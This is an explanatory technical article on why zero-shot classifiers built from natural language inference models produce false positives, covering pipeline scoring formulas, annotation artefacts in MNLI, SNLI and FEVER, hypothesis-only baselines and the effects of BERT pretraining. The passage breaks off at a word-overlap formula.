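# Spurious rules and false positives in zero-shot classifiers built from natural language inference models

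## How an inference model is turned into a classifier

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding how one text, the premise, relates to another, the hypothesis. The premise entails the hypothesis if anyone who accepts the premise must also accept the hypothesis. It may instead contradict the hypothesis, or do neither, in which case the pair is neutral. Researchers created the task to measure how well language models handle the meaning of sentences, and later used it to classify text. To do this, a user writes a label as a sentence, such as "This text is about politics", and gives it to an NLI model as the hypothesis, with a news article as the premise. If the model outputs "entailment", the article gets the label. This is called zero-shot classification because the model was not trained on any examples with that label.

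The method is popular and takes little computing power. Laurer, van Atteveldt and colleagues (2023), in *Building Efficient Universal Classifiers with Natural Language Inference*, counted more than 55 million downloads of their older classifiers of this type by December 2023. The models are small compared with chatbots, and adding a label only requires writing a new sentence.

Such classifiers also characteristically produce false positives, which means they assign labels to texts the labels don't apply to. Some false positives seem to follow a simple rule, such as "give the label to any text that contains the label's word". This kind of rule is called a spurious rule, or shortcut. It predicts the right answer in the training data but isn't the reason the answer is right, so it fails elsewhere. Tracing a particular false positive to a particular rule is difficult, partly because the step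 that turns inferences into labels can produce false positives even without a spurious rule.

### The inference task and its training data

*A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced the Multi-Genre NLI corpus (MNLI), with 433,000 sentence pairs. It is the largest of the three datasets relevant here. In one pair, a nearly pure example of entailment, the premise is "At 8:34, the Boston Center controller received a third transmission from American 11", and the hypothesis is "The Boston Center controller got a third transmission from American 11."

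One pair labeled neutral is "I am a lacto-vegetarian" followed by "I enjoy eating cheese too much to abstain from dairy." Lacto-vegetarians do eat dairy, but the speaker might do so for a reason other than loving cheese. One of the four people who rechecked this pair chose entailment, so even human readers can disagree about which class a pair belongs to. A pair labeled contradiction in the same corpus is "Met my first girlfriend that way" followed by "I didn't meet my first girlfriend until later."

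Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses. Each worker received one sentence from an existing text and wrote three new ones: one that was definitely correct given the first, one that might be correct, and one that was definitely incorrect. The three classes are therefore equally large. The texts come from ten genres, including travel guides, government reports, telephone transcripts and fiction. About 393,000 of the pairs, from five of the genres, are training data. Williams and colleagues had four more workers label each of the remaining pairs, and individual labels matched the majority label 88.7% of the time.

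*FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) introduced a fact-checking dataset of 185,445 claims. Annotators turned Wikipedia sentences into short claims and altered many of them, for example by negating a claim or swapping one entity for another. In a separate round, annotators who did not know the source sentence marked each claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. When the dataset is used for NLI, the Wikipedia evidence is the premise and the claim is the hypothesis. The training set has 80,035 supported claims, 29,775 refuted ones and 35,639 with too little information. Claims in the last group have no evidence attached, so Thorne and colleagues supplied a premise for their own models by drawing a sentence from the nearest Wikipedia page or at random from all of Wikipedia.

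Their guidelines also show how strict entailment can be. The sentence "Shakira is a Colombian singer, songwriter, dancer, and record producer" does not refute the claim "Shakira is Canadian", because people can hold two citizenships. Annotators had to choose "not enough information" in such cases.

The third dataset, RTE, comes from the older Recognising Textual Entailment challenges. In *Issues with Entailment-based Zero-shot Text Classification*, Ma, Yao and colleagues (2021) attribute the large differences they saw between training runs on RTE to its small size.

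None of these collections was built for classification. Laurer and colleagues point out that the crowd workers were not told to write sentences like "This text is about topic X". A classifier built on such data therefore relies on hypotheses of a form that is rare in its training data.

### From a label to a hypothesis

The usual form of the method goes back to Yin, Hay and Roth (2019), in *Benchmarking Zero-shot Text Classification*. Most earlier work had trained a classifier on some of a dataset's labels and tested it on the others, and the labels were nearly always topics. Yin and his co-authors wanted a classifier that could handle emotions and emergencies as well as topics, and whose developers never used any labelled data for the labels in question. They started from how a person might do the job, by putting the label into a sentence ("the text is about sports") and asking whether the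 sentence is true of the text.

They began with BERT, a language model that Google had pretrained on general text, and fine-tuned separate copies of it on MNLI, RTE and FEVER. They first reduced each dataset to two classes, entailment and non-entailment, and counted neutral pairs as non-entailment. This makes sense for classification because neither a soup recipe nor a text that denies having anything to do with politics should get the label "politics".

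At test time, the classifier uses the input text, unchanged, as the premise. The label fills a gap in a template sentence to form the hypothesis, and the template depends on the aspect of the text that the labels describe. Yin and colleagues filled the gap with either the label's name or its definition in WordNet, an electronic dictionary of English.

| Aspect | Template | Gap filled by name | Gap filled by WordNet definition |
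|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | this text is about … | sports | an active diversion requiring physical exertion and competition |
| Emotion | this text expresses … | anger | a strong emotion; a feeling that is oriented toward some real or supposed grievance |
| Situation | The people there need … | shelter | a structure that provides privacy and protection from danger |

A label counts as positive if the model classifies either of its two hypotheses as entailed. Compared with using one hypothesis, this rule can only add labels, so it may find more true labels but also risks adding false ones. The definitions alone usually did worse than the names.

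Template wording varies more than the table shows. Ma and colleagues, who followed the same scheme, list "It is related with" for topics and "This person feels" for emotions. They found that templates that seem equally sensible to a human reader can give quite different accuracy on film reviews.

The last step is to choose among the labels. In this benchmark, each topic or emotion text has exactly one correct label, so the classifier picks the label with the highest probability of entailment. A situation text can have several correct labels, so the classifier assigns every label it predicts to be entailed, or "none" if there are no such labels.

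### How the common software scores a label

Many people use the method through the zero-shot classification pipeline in Transformers, Hugging Face's open-source library. The pipeline's default model at launch was Facebook's *bart-large-mnli*, a version of the pretrained model BART trained further on MNLI. The default template is "This example is {}.", with the label in place of the braces. The pipeline pairs the text with each label and runs the model once per pair.

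Here the software departs from the design of Yin and his co-authors. The BART model keeps all three classes, and for each pair it outputs three raw numbers called logits. To turn logits into probabilities one raises the constant e to the power of each and divides by the sum of the results, an operation known as softmax. Writing E, N and C for the logits of entailment, neutral and contradiction, the probability of entailment on the original inference task is

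`exp(E) / (exp(E) + exp(N) + exp(C))`

The pipeline does not return this figure for a three-class model. It uses one of two other formulas, which a reply in the forum thread *New pipeline for zero-shot text classification* spells out and which the library's code still follows. If the user allows only one label per text, which is the default, the pipeline applies the softmax to the entailment logits of all K candidate labels:

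`score of label i = exp(E_i) / (exp(E_1) + exp(E_2) + … + exp(E_K))`

These scores always add up to one, and the neutral and contradiction logits have no influence on them. If the user allows several labels (an option now named `multi_label`, originally `multi_class`), the pipeline treats each label separately and sets its entailment logit against its contradiction logit:

`score of label i = exp(E_i) / (exp(E_i) + exp(C_i))`

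A user who supplies only one candidate label gets the second formula whatever the setting, because a softmax over a single number always returns 100%. This formula also omits the neutral logit. The sample code on Facebook's model card includes the comment "we throw away 'neutral'".

In an invented example, the text is "The bakery on Mill Street opens at seven", the label is "health", and the model outputs logits of −1 for entailment, 4 for neutral and −3 for contradiction. The exponentials are about 0.37, 54.6 and 0.05. With all three classes included, the probability of entailment is 0.37 divided by 55.02, or 0.7%, and the probability of neutral is 99.2%. Neutral is a good answer for the inference task, because a bakery's opening hours have no bearing on whether the text is about health. The two-way score, which leaves out neutral, is 0.37 divided by 0.42, or 88%. A classifier that accepts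 labels above 50%, or even above 80%, would therefore produce a false positive, although the inference model made no mistake.

The two-way score is the conditional probability of entailment given that the pair is not neutral. It depends only on the difference between E and C (here 2), so it would be the same whether the neutral logit were 4 or 40. In most of the pairs that a classifier has to score, the text and label are unrelated and neutral is the right class, so the formula leaves out the logit that would identify these pairs.

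How often this happens is an empirical question. The problem does not arise when a model gives unrelated labels a higher contradiction logit than entailment logit, as in Facebook's own sample. With several labels allowed, the sentence "one day I will see the world" scores 0.995 for travel and 0.938 for exploration, but only 0.006 for dancing and 0.002 for cooking. However, the publisher chose that sample for its model card. In *New pipeline for zero-shot text classification*, one user reported many scores above 0.9 for a list of custom tags with several labels allowed, which is consistent with the arithmetic. Without the texts and tags, though, nobody can tell how many of those scores were wrong.

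Models with two classes avoid this problem. Laurer and colleagues merge neutral with contradiction before training, as Yin and his co-authors did, and number the classes so that the same pipeline can use the resulting model. The pipeline then compares entailment with non-entailment, so neutral cases correctly count against the label. Merging the probabilities in the bakery example would leave 0.7% for entailment and 99.3% for everything else. The risk therefore depends on how many classes the chosen model has, even when the function, text, label and settings are the same.

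With the one-label formula, the pipeline ranks labels by their raw entailment logits, while the original method ranks them by their probability of entailment, and the two orders can differ. Suppose label A has logits of 2, 2 and −4 (entailment, neutral, contradiction) and label B has 1.5, −0.75 and −0.75. The three-way probability of entailment is 50% for A and 83% for B, so the original method ranks B first. The pipeline compares only the entailment logits, 2 and 1.5, and returns A with a score of 62%.

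### Where false positives come from

One source of false positives is a spurious rule that raises the score of a wrong label. For example, the sentence "Volunteers took down the last shelter after every family had gone home" does not entail the hypothesis "The people there need shelter", because nobody in it needs shelter any more. If the model still outputs a high probability of entailment, the error comes from what it learned, and the shared word "shelter" is a likely cause. A counterfactual edit, which changes a small part of the input and leaves the rest alone, can test this. If replacing "shelter" with "tent" in the sentence makes the score fall sharply, the prediction depended on the shared word, since the situation is the same. The model could also have learned a rule based on a single word such as "not", or on the length of the hypothesis.

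False positives also arise when the software must pick one label even though all of them score low. Ma and colleagues give real examples from Snips, a set of voice-assistant commands with seven possible intents. For the command "make me a reservation in tn somewhere nearby for a party of 4", their MNLI-trained model gave the correct intent, booking a restaurant, an entailment probability of 0.012. Adding a song to a playlist got 0.017, so it was chosen instead. For a command that rated a "saga" two stars out of six, the top label from their RTE-trained model had a probability of 0.001. Scores this low amount to a rejection of every label, but the rule that the highest score wins turned them into an assignment that looked confident.

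The reservation case also shows why the right label scored so low. When Ma and colleagues changed the hypothesis from "I want to book a restaurant" to "I want to book a place", the probability rose from 0.012 to 0.918. The low score is defensible as inference, because a reservation for four does not strictly imply a restaurant. But it is useless for sorting commands, because people label a text by what it is most likely about, even when the text does not entail it.

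The pipeline's one-label score doesn't show whether the model had to choose among labels that don't apply. For example, the bakery sentence might get entailment logits of −1, −5 and −5 for the labels "health", "politics" and "sports", none of which applies. "Health" then scores 96%, and the output doesn't include its three-way probability of entailment, which was only 0.7%.

Other false positives come from the scoring formula or the threshold, like the 88% for "health" when several labels are allowed. Thresholds matter even where the formula is sound. In a part of their benchmark where the model gets training data for some labels, Yin and colleagues had to handicap those labels by choosing one over an untrained label only if its score was at least 0.05 higher. They tuned that margin on labelled development data. A user with a truly new label has no such data and has to guess the threshold.

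A researcher with access to the logits can often tell these cases apart. Recomputing the score with neutral included removes an error caused by the formula but does not affect a spurious rule. Adding a "none" option removes the forced choice but does not recover the right label, so the diner with the party of four would get no label instead of a wrong one. If the three-way probability of the wrong label is high, neither remedy helps, and the error must come from the model or from an ambiguous text.

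The sources of error can also combine, so a single error is poor evidence of any one source. When a label wins by 0.017 to 0.012, a small effect from one shared word or the random seed used in training could have decided the result. A weak rule can therefore cause many false positives when the classifier must choose a label, but hardly any when it can assign none. Counting wrong labels on a one-label benchmark does not measure how strongly the model follows a rule.

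### Counting the errors

Two ratios describe how a classifier does on a given label. Precision is the share of the assigned labels that are right. Recall is the share of the true labels that the classifier found. False positives lower precision, missed labels lower recall, and a user can nearly always buy one with the other by moving the threshold. F1 combines them as their harmonic mean:

`F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)`

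F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two, so a classifier cannot get a good F1 by assigning a label to everything. Macro F1 averages F1 equally over all classes, so a class with fifty texts counts as much as a class with five thousand. Weighted F1, which Yin and colleagues report for emotions and situations, weights each class by its size.

Precision depends heavily on how common the label is. For example, a classifier might find 90% of the texts to which a label applies and wrongly assign it to 5% of the others. Its precision would be much lower on a collection of 10,000 texts where the label is rare than on one of the same size where it is common.

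| | Rare label | Common label |
|---|---|---|
| Texts to which it applies | 100 | 5,000 |
| Correctly assigned | 90 | 4,500 |
| Wrongly assigned | 495 | 250 |
| Recall | 90% | 90% |
| Precision | 15% | 95% |
| F1 for the label | 0.26 | 0.92 |

The classifier makes each kind of error at the same rate in both columns. But when only 100 texts belong under the rare label and 9,900 don't, a 5% error rate on the 9,900 produces 495 wrong assignments, and more than five in six of the classifier's assignments of the rare label are wrong. To reach even 50% precision on that label at the same recall, it would have to wrongly assign the label to fewer than 1% of the texts that don't belong under it.

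Summary figures can hide this. In the collection with the rare label, the classifier gets 95% of its decisions right. With "has the label" and "does not have it" as the two classes, its weighted F1 is 0.97 and its macro F1 is 0.62. Laurer and colleagues prefer balanced accuracy, the average recall across classes, because many of their datasets have classes of unequal size and they find it easier to interpret than macro F1. Balanced accuracy prevents a classifier from scoring well by ignoring the small classes, but it is a poor guide to false positives. It is 92.5% in both columns of the table, although the assigned label is right 15% of the time in one and 95% in the other.

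Benchmarks with equally sized classes don't show how much precision falls when a topic is rare. The topic test set of Yin and his co-authors, for example, has ten topics with 10,000 texts each. Precision is likely to be far lower in a search for a topic that appears in one of every thousand messages. When several labels are allowed, each additional label adds another chance of a false positive. With ten inapplicable labels and a 5% error rate on each, a text receives an average of 0.5 false labels.

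Label frequency also makes errors harder to interpret. In the situation data, Yin and colleagues got good F1 scores for "water", "shelter" and "food" and poor ones for "evacuation", "infrastructure" and "regime change". They suggested that the first three are common words that a system can easily match to the text, which would be a keyword rule, and that they are also more frequent classes. Frequency alone could explain much of the difference. "Regime change" applies to only 80 of the 5,956 texts, and at the error rates of the imaginary classifier above, its F1 would be 0.32, against 0.84 for "medical assistance", which applies to 1,046. But frequency cannot explain all of it, because "infrastructure" applies to 445 texts, nearly as many as the 492 for "water".

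## What the inference training data teach

The crowd workers who wrote the hypotheses for MNLI had different writing habits for each class, so the wording of a hypothesis often reveals its class even without the premise. Such patterns are called annotation artefacts. They matter for zero-shot classification because the classifier puts the candidate label in the hypothesis.

### How writers' habits became clues

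Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, studied MNLI and its predecessor SNLI, a Stanford corpus of about 570,000 pairs whose premises are photo captions. Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses for both corpora in the same way. One SNLI premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. The entailed hypothesis is vaguer than the premise ("There are at least three people on a loading dock"). The neutral one adds a motive, that she is providing for her family. The contradictory one adds the word "not".

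To find out which words went with which class, Gururangan and colleagues computed the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of each pair of word and class:

`PMI(word, class) = log( p(word, class) / (p(word) × p(class)) )`

PMI is zero when a word is as common in a class as it would be by chance, and positive when it is more common. The researchers added 100 to every count before calculating PMI, so that a rare word couldn't top the list just because it appeared a few times in one class. The habits in the table are their interpretation of the words they found.

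| Class | Likely habit | Typical words |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Replace a specific word or number with a vaguer one | animal, instrument, outdoors, some, various |
| Neutral | Add a plausible detail or a reason | tall, sad, popular, favorite, because |
| Contradiction | Negate the premise, or describe an activity that rules it out | nobody, no, never, nothing, sleeping |

The instructions may have caused some of these habits. The SNLI guidelines paired a sample premise about two dogs running through a field with the entailed sentence "There are animals outdoors." "Animal" and "outdoors" are among the five words most closely associated with entailment in SNLI.

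The length of a hypothesis also helps predict its label. In SNLI the median neutral hypothesis has nine tokens (words and punctuation marks), while 60% of entailed hypotheses have seven or fewer. Some workers seem to have written entailed hypotheses just by deleting words from the premise, since 8.8% of entailed hypotheses contain only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. Length is less informative in MNLI, perhaps because its texts are more varied.

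If nearly all hypotheses with "nobody" are contradictions, a model can learn to output "contradiction" for that word and ignore the premise. Such artefacts do not make the individual pairs wrong, since "Nobody is sleeping" does contradict a premise about a sleeping man. Each word also explains only a small share of the contradictions. Of the five words most closely tied to contradiction in MNLI, the most common appears in only 7.6% of contradictions.

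FEVER has a similar problem, because its annotators produced many false claims by altering true ones. In an analysis in *FaVIQ* (2021), the six two-word sequences most closely tied to refuted claims are all negative or restrictive, such as "is not", "is only" and "incapable of". According to *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* (2019), 57.6% of the refuted claims in FEVER's development set contain at least one of the 1,000 sequences that rank highest as clues in the training set.

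### Guessing the class without the premise

Researchers train a model on the hypotheses alone to measure how well all the clues together predict the class, which a word list doesn't show. If the model scores higher than always choosing the most common class would, the hypotheses contain information about the answer.

Gururangan and colleagues did this with fastText, a simple classifier based on single words and pairs of neighbouring words. In the same year, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, trained a small neural network on the hypotheses of ten datasets. The result has held up with newer models. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, got their best MNLI score from a large version of Google's T5. In December 2025, Román Jaimes, in *Mitigating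 Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, repeated the test on SNLI with the compact model ELECTRA-Small before trying a method for removing the clues.

| Source | Model | Dataset | Accuracy, hypothesis only | Commonest class or chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gururangan and colleagues | fastText | SNLI | 67.0% | 34.3% |
| Poliak and colleagues | Small neural network | SNLI | 69.0% | 34.3% |
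| Román Jaimes | ELECTRA-Small | SNLI | 61.6% | 33.3% |
| Gururangan and colleagues | fastText | MNLI | 53.9% | 35.4% |
| Elazar and colleagues | T5 (large) | MNLI | 61.7% | 35.4% |

With both sentences, ELECTRA-Small got 89.4%. Román Jaimes concludes that any accuracy between 33.3% and 61.6% probably comes from spurious correlations rather than inference. This conclusion is too strong, because a model could also get 60% by using the premise badly. The 61.6% figure also isn't a natural boundary, since fastText got 67.0% from the same corpus in 2018. The replication does confirm that the clues are strong. In the SNLI training data, Román Jaimes counted 1,784 occurrences of "nobody is", all in contradictions, and 3,737 of "is sleeping", 86% of them in contradictions.

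The three datasets used for zero-shot classifiers differ considerably in how well a model can do from the hypothesis alone. The best hypothesis-only model of Elazar and colleagues beat always guessing the most common class by 10.5 points on RTE and by 26 on MNLI. For FEVER, *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) reports that RoBERTa scored 61.5% from the claim alone and 88.9% with the evidence.

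Success without the premise isn't always due to a spurious rule. One of the datasets that Poliak and colleagues tested asks whether the participants in an event had certain properties. Their model could tell that "Experts were sentient" is true and "The campaign was sentient" is false, which takes only some knowledge of what the words mean. In another dataset, the clue was bad grammar, because automatic word replacement had garbled many of the non-entailed sentences. In a sample of sentences the model classified correctly, 20% of the non-entailed ones were grammatical, compared with 88% of the entailed ones. On four of the ten datasets, the model did no better than always choosing the most common class.

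### What a biased hypothesis does to a classifier

A clue in an NLI test set affects only the pairs that contain it. A classifier, however, compares the same few hypotheses with every text, so a bias attached to one of them recurs throughout the collection. A simple additive score can illustrate the effect:

`score(text, label) = fit(text, label) + bias(label word) + bias(template)`

Suppose a model must label a mildly negative film review either "great" or "terrible", and it has a bias towards "great". In this illustration, "fit" is how well the label suits the text, and the two biases are the amounts the model would add or subtract for the wording of the hypothesis, whatever the text. The numbers are invented, and real models don't compute their scores this way.

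| | "great" | "terrible" |
|---|---|---|
| Fit with the review | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Label-word bias | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Score with a template bias of −2 | −0.8 | −1.0 |
| Score with a template bias of +0.5 | 1.7 | 1.5 |

If the labels compete, "great" wins by 0.2 with either template. The template bias cancels because it adds the same amount to both labels. It also cancels in the single-label formula of the Transformers pipeline, since adding b to every entailment logit multiplies each exponential by e^b, which drops out of the fraction. The label-word bias remains, and without it "terrible" would have won by 0.8.

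If the classifier instead assigns every label that scores above zero, the outcome depends on the template bias. With a bias of −2 the review gets no label, and with +0.5 it gets both. The label-word bias still has an effect, equivalent to lowering the threshold for "great" alone by 1.0. Tuning one threshold for all labels can correct for the template bias but not for the differences between label words.

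The artefacts suggest that labels such as "animals" or "outdoors" might produce false positives, because vague words are associated with entailment. The classifier might also miss texts that deserve a label such as "no injuries", because "no" is associated with contradiction. The short template "This text is about …" could raise the scores of all labels together, since about half of the SNLI hypotheses with five tokens or fewer are entailments.

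Replacing a label with its dictionary definition, as Yin and colleagues did, would introduce other biases. Their WordNet definition of "sports" ends in "competition", and Poliak and colleagues found that 88% of the SNLI hypotheses with that word are neutral, though there were only 24 of them. All of this is extrapolation, partly from SNLI, which Yin and colleagues didn't use for training.

### Why negative film reviews came out positive

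Ma and colleagues report a case that looks like label-word bias. They tested models trained on RTE, MNLI and FEVER on SST-2, a set of positive and negative sentences from film reviews, using the hypotheses "The movie is great" and "The movie is terrible". All three models tended to classify negative sentences as positive. For example, all three misclassified "outer-space buffs might love this film, but others will find its pleasures intermittent".

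Ma and colleagues found that "great" is much more common than "terrible" in all three training sets, and suggest this may be the reason. They also tried other hypotheses, and the table gives each model's accuracy. Always choosing the more common class would score 50.9%. The last column is for BERT without NLI training, used with its original pretraining task of judging whether one passage follows another.

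| Hypotheses | RTE | MNLI | FEVER | BERT without NLI training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The movie is great/terrible | 52.5% | 67.5% | 71.7% | 79.7% |
| The movie is good/bad | 52.6% | 75.8% | 78.3% | 78.9% |
| The person feels good/bad | 63.5% | 78.3% | 82.9% | 69.3% |

Changing the hypotheses from "The movie is great/terrible" to "The person feels good/bad" raised each NLI model's accuracy by about 11 points. This fits the conjecture, because a model with a bias towards "great" should do better without that word. BERT without NLI training lost more than ten points after the same change, so the new hypotheses aren't simply better for any model.

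But that change replaces both the label words and the template, and the middle row separates their effects. For the MNLI model, changing only the label words accounts for 8.3 points of the gain, and then changing the template adds another 2.5. For FEVER, the figures are 6.6 and 4.6. For RTE, the label words made a difference of 0.1 points and the template 10.9. The results therefore fit the conjecture fairly well for MNLI and FEVER, but removing "great" hardly affected the RTE model. That model may have had a similar bias towards "good", or some other problem with sentences about films.

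The additive illustration also leaves out how the template's wording affects the fit of each label. "The person feels bad" is a claim about someone's feelings, and a negative review may be better evidence for that than for a claim about the film. If the template added the same amount to both labels, changing it could never change the winner, and the last two rows would be identical.

Word frequency is in any case an incomplete explanation. A common word creates a bias towards entailment only if it appears in entailed hypotheses more often than in others. Ma and colleagues give no counts for "great" and "terrible" and don't break the comparison down by class, although they did so for the word "zero" in FEVER. If "great" were mostly a detail that workers added to make a sentence neutral, like "popular" or "favorite", its frequency would count against the positive label. The number needed is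 the one that Poliak and colleagues computed for other words, the share of hypotheses with a given word that belong to each class:

`p(class | word) = count(word, class) / count(word)`

Other explanations are possible. "Terrible" is a stronger word than "bad", and a lukewarm review doesn't entail that the film is terrible. The sentence about outer-space buffs may not entail either hypothesis, in which case both labels were poor options. The word "love" in the review could also have raised the score for "great". That would be a keyword rule, which depends on the text, whereas a label-word bias would affect the scores for any text.

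Accuracy alone can't settle this, because it doesn't show how many of the corrected errors were negative reviews. A more direct test would compare the two hypotheses' scores on many texts unrelated to films or feelings. If "The movie is great" still scored higher on average, the texts would be very unlikely to explain the difference.

### Available rules and learned rules

All the statistics on hypotheses describe the data, so they show that a model could have learned certain rules, but not that it did. Gururangan and colleagues split the test sets into "easy" pairs, which fastText got right from the hypothesis alone, and "hard" pairs, which it got wrong. The best of three models with access to both sentences scored 87.6% on the easy MNLI pairs and 64.1% on the hard ones, and they concluded that such models rely heavily on artefacts. But the split can't rule out that the hard pairs are also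 harder for other reasons, such as an unclear relation between the sentences.

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested directly whether models ignore the premise. They chose SNLI pairs that a simple model or one that saw only the hypothesis got right, and rewrote the premise so that the correct class changed while the hypothesis stayed the same. For the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert", they moved the girl in the premise from a green field to the Sahara. A model that ignored the premise would have kept its old answer. RoBERTa, trained on ordinary SNLI pairs, gave the correct new answer in about 73% of the 300 cases. It was right 76% of the time when the correct class changed from entailment to neutral or contradiction, the change that matters most for false positives. Srikanth and Rudinger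 call hypothesis-only results "agnostic warning signs" because they give reason to suspect a model but don't prove that it ignores the premise.

The answer also depends on the training data. Elazar and colleagues replaced premises with random ones from the same dataset, which should make nearly every pair neutral or non-entailed. They counted how often a model dropped its original prediction of entailment or contradiction. BERT-base, which Yin and colleagues fine-tuned, did so 99.8% of the time after training on RTE but only 74.6% after training on MNLI. The MNLI model therefore kept about a quarter of these predictions even when the premise was unrelated, which is good evidence that it sometimes relied on the hypothesis alone.

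The figure for MNLI combines entailment with contradiction, so it is unclear how far this leads to false positives. If most of the predictions that survived were contradictions triggered by words like "never", they would cause few false positives in a classifier. The near-perfect result for RTE doesn't rule out spurious rules either. Elazar and colleagues point out that a model that relies on shared words could pass this test almost perfectly, because two randomly paired sentences seldom have many words in common.

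## What pretraining contributes

A language model processes far more text in pretraining than in NLI training, so a classifier may have picked up some of its rules before it was trained on any labelled pairs. Researchers can check this by testing the model before NLI training. If it already makes a certain kind of error, the NLI data can't be the only cause.

### BERT as a classifier without NLI training

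Google pretrained BERT to fill in hidden words and to do next sentence prediction (NSP). In NSP, BERT received two passages and predicted whether the second followed the first in the source. In half of the pairs it did, and in the other half the second passage was a random one from elsewhere in the collection.

Like NLI, NSP takes two texts and returns a probability, so BERT can be used in the zero-shot method without fine-tuning. Ma and colleagues did this to see how far accuracy would fall without NLI data. They kept the same texts and templates, filled each template with the label's name, and chose the label whose sentence had the highest NSP probability. Because NSP doesn't predict a directional relation like entailment, they also ran every pair in reverse, with the label sentence first.

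The table gives accuracy for the first four datasets and weighted F1 for the last two, all in per cent. Word2Vec and ESA are older methods that need no NLI data either. Word2Vec compares the text and label by their word vectors, and ESA compares them by their related Wikipedia concepts.

| Method | Yahoo topics | AG News | Film reviews | Snips intents | Emotions | Situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
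| Most common label | 10.0 | 25.0 | 50.9 | 17.7 | 5.9 | 11.0 |
| Word2Vec | 35.7 | 44.1 | 53.7 | 63.6 | 6.9 | 15.6 |
| ESA | 28.6 | 73.3 | 55.5 | 63.4 | 8.0 | 26.0 |
| BERT trained on RTE | 43.8 | 56.7 | 52.5 | 56.4 | 12.6 | 37.2 |
| BERT trained on FEVER | 40.1 | 78.3 | 71.7 | 69.4 | 24.7 | 21.0 |
| BERT trained on MNLI (best overall run) | 49.1 | 77.7 | 67.5 | 77.6 | 19.9 | 14.5 |
| Untuned BERT, NSP | 50.6 | 72.1 | 73.9 | 73.4 | 16.5 | 25.8 |
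| Untuned BERT, NSP reversed | 53.1 | 78.3 | 79.7 | 81.3 | 16.1 | 19.9 |

With the pairs reversed, untuned BERT beat the best MNLI run on topics, news, film reviews and intents. Its lead was 12.2 points on film reviews but only 0.6 on AG News, and it depended on the order of the pairs and the template. In the normal order, untuned BERT fell behind the MNLI model on AG News and Snips. Ma and colleagues suggest that the reversed order reads better with their templates. For the command "play the god that failed on vimeo", BERT found the right intent when "I want to play music" came first, but chose adding a song to a playlist when the command came first. The lead on film reviews also disappears with the template about how a person feels, as the earlier comparison showed. So NLI training isn't necessary for this level of accuracy on concrete labels, but the table doesn't show that it is generally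 harmful.

Ma and colleagues conjecture that next sentence prediction (NSP) taught BERT to recognise when two passages belong together, which they call coherence. Consecutive passages usually share a topic and often a sentiment, and random pairs usually don't, so a model can do well at NSP by learning to distinguish one topic or sentiment from another. A sentence naming the right topic would then seem a more plausible continuation of a text than one naming the wrong topic. Training on a limited set of NLI pairs might weaken this ability and teach the model rules based on which words occur together.

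On AG News, ESA, one of the two older methods, does slightly better than untuned BERT in the normal order, so simple association between words is enough for much of that task. On film reviews, both older methods score within five points of always choosing the most common label. BERT scores far higher, so it must have learned something about sentiment that these similarity measures miss. It is unclear whether BERT learned this from NSP or from filling in hidden words, because Ma and colleagues didn't test a BERT pretrained on only one of the two tasks.

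There is better evidence that further training can greatly reduce a model's ability to tell topics apart. Ma and colleagues also trained BERT on CommitmentBank, an inference dataset drawn from naturally occurring discourse. The resulting model scored 19.9% on Yahoo topics, and a model trained on MNLI and then CommitmentBank scored 17.8%, while untuned BERT scored more than 50%.

### What coherence costs when several labels are allowed

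Coherence is a sensible rule for choosing one topic out of ten, because the right topic is usually the one most closely related to the text, but it works poorly for deciding whether a label applies at all. For example, the earlier sentence about volunteers taking down the last shelter is quite coherent with "The people there need shelter" but doesn't entail it.

The situation dataset tests this because its texts can have several of eleven labels or none, and "none" is the main class. Ma and colleagues accepted every label that untuned BERT predicted to be a next sentence. Untuned BERT and the FEVER model averaged about 6.2 to 8.3 labels per text. This range includes untuned BERT's results with the text first and with the label first. The RTE and MNLI models averaged about one label, close to the true number.

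If the true average is one label per text, a classifier that assigns 6.2 gets at least 5.2 wrong on average, and its precision over all assignments can't exceed about 16%. At 8.3 labels, the limit is about 12%. These errors don't affect results on Yahoo topics or Snips, where only the ranking of the labels matters, because a model can classify nearly every label as a plausible neighbour of the text and still rank the right one first.

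Ma and colleagues attribute the difference to entailment being the stricter task, since much more can plausibly follow a text than the text entails. NSP's negative examples probably make this worse, because a random passage is usually about a different subject. BERT therefore got little practice at rejecting a sentence that is on the right subject but unsupported. After a report of an earthquake, "The people there need water" and "The people there need food" are both plausible next sentences, even if the report mentions neither water nor food.

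The FEVER model complicates this explanation because it was trained on NLI and still assigned as many labels as untuned BERT. NLI training alone therefore doesn't make a classifier strict. The share of entailed pairs in the training data doesn't seem to explain the difference either. Supported claims make up 55% of FEVER's training set, and only a third of MNLI's pairs are entailments, but about half of RTE's pairs are entailments and the RTE model was strict.

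The FEVER model may also have behaved like untuned BERT because of how researchers supply evidence for FEVER claims that have none. If they draw it at random from Wikipedia, as Thorne and colleagues did in one of their two set-ups, many negative pairs are easy to spot by topic, much like those in NSP. MNLI's neutral hypotheses are harder negatives, because a worker wrote each one to fit its premise. Ma and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

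A model can assign a realistic number of labels and still choose the wrong ones. The MNLI model assigned about one label per text, but its F1 of 14.5% was the lowest of all the BERT models on this dataset and not far above the 11.0% for always choosing the most common label. The RTE model assigned a similar number of labels and scored 37.2%, partly because it was the best of the models at recognising "none". Untuned BERT scored higher than the MNLI model despite its many false positives, because it assigned more than half of the available labels and so included many of the true ones.

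### Where the word-overlap rule comes from

A rule that treats shared words as a sign of entailment could also have come from pretraining, since neighbouring passages tend to share words. Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022), in *Looking at the Overlooked*, tested whether BERT has this rule before it sees any NLI examples. They define overlap as the share of the hypothesis's words that also appear in the premise:

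`overlap = |words in both| / |words in hypothesis|`

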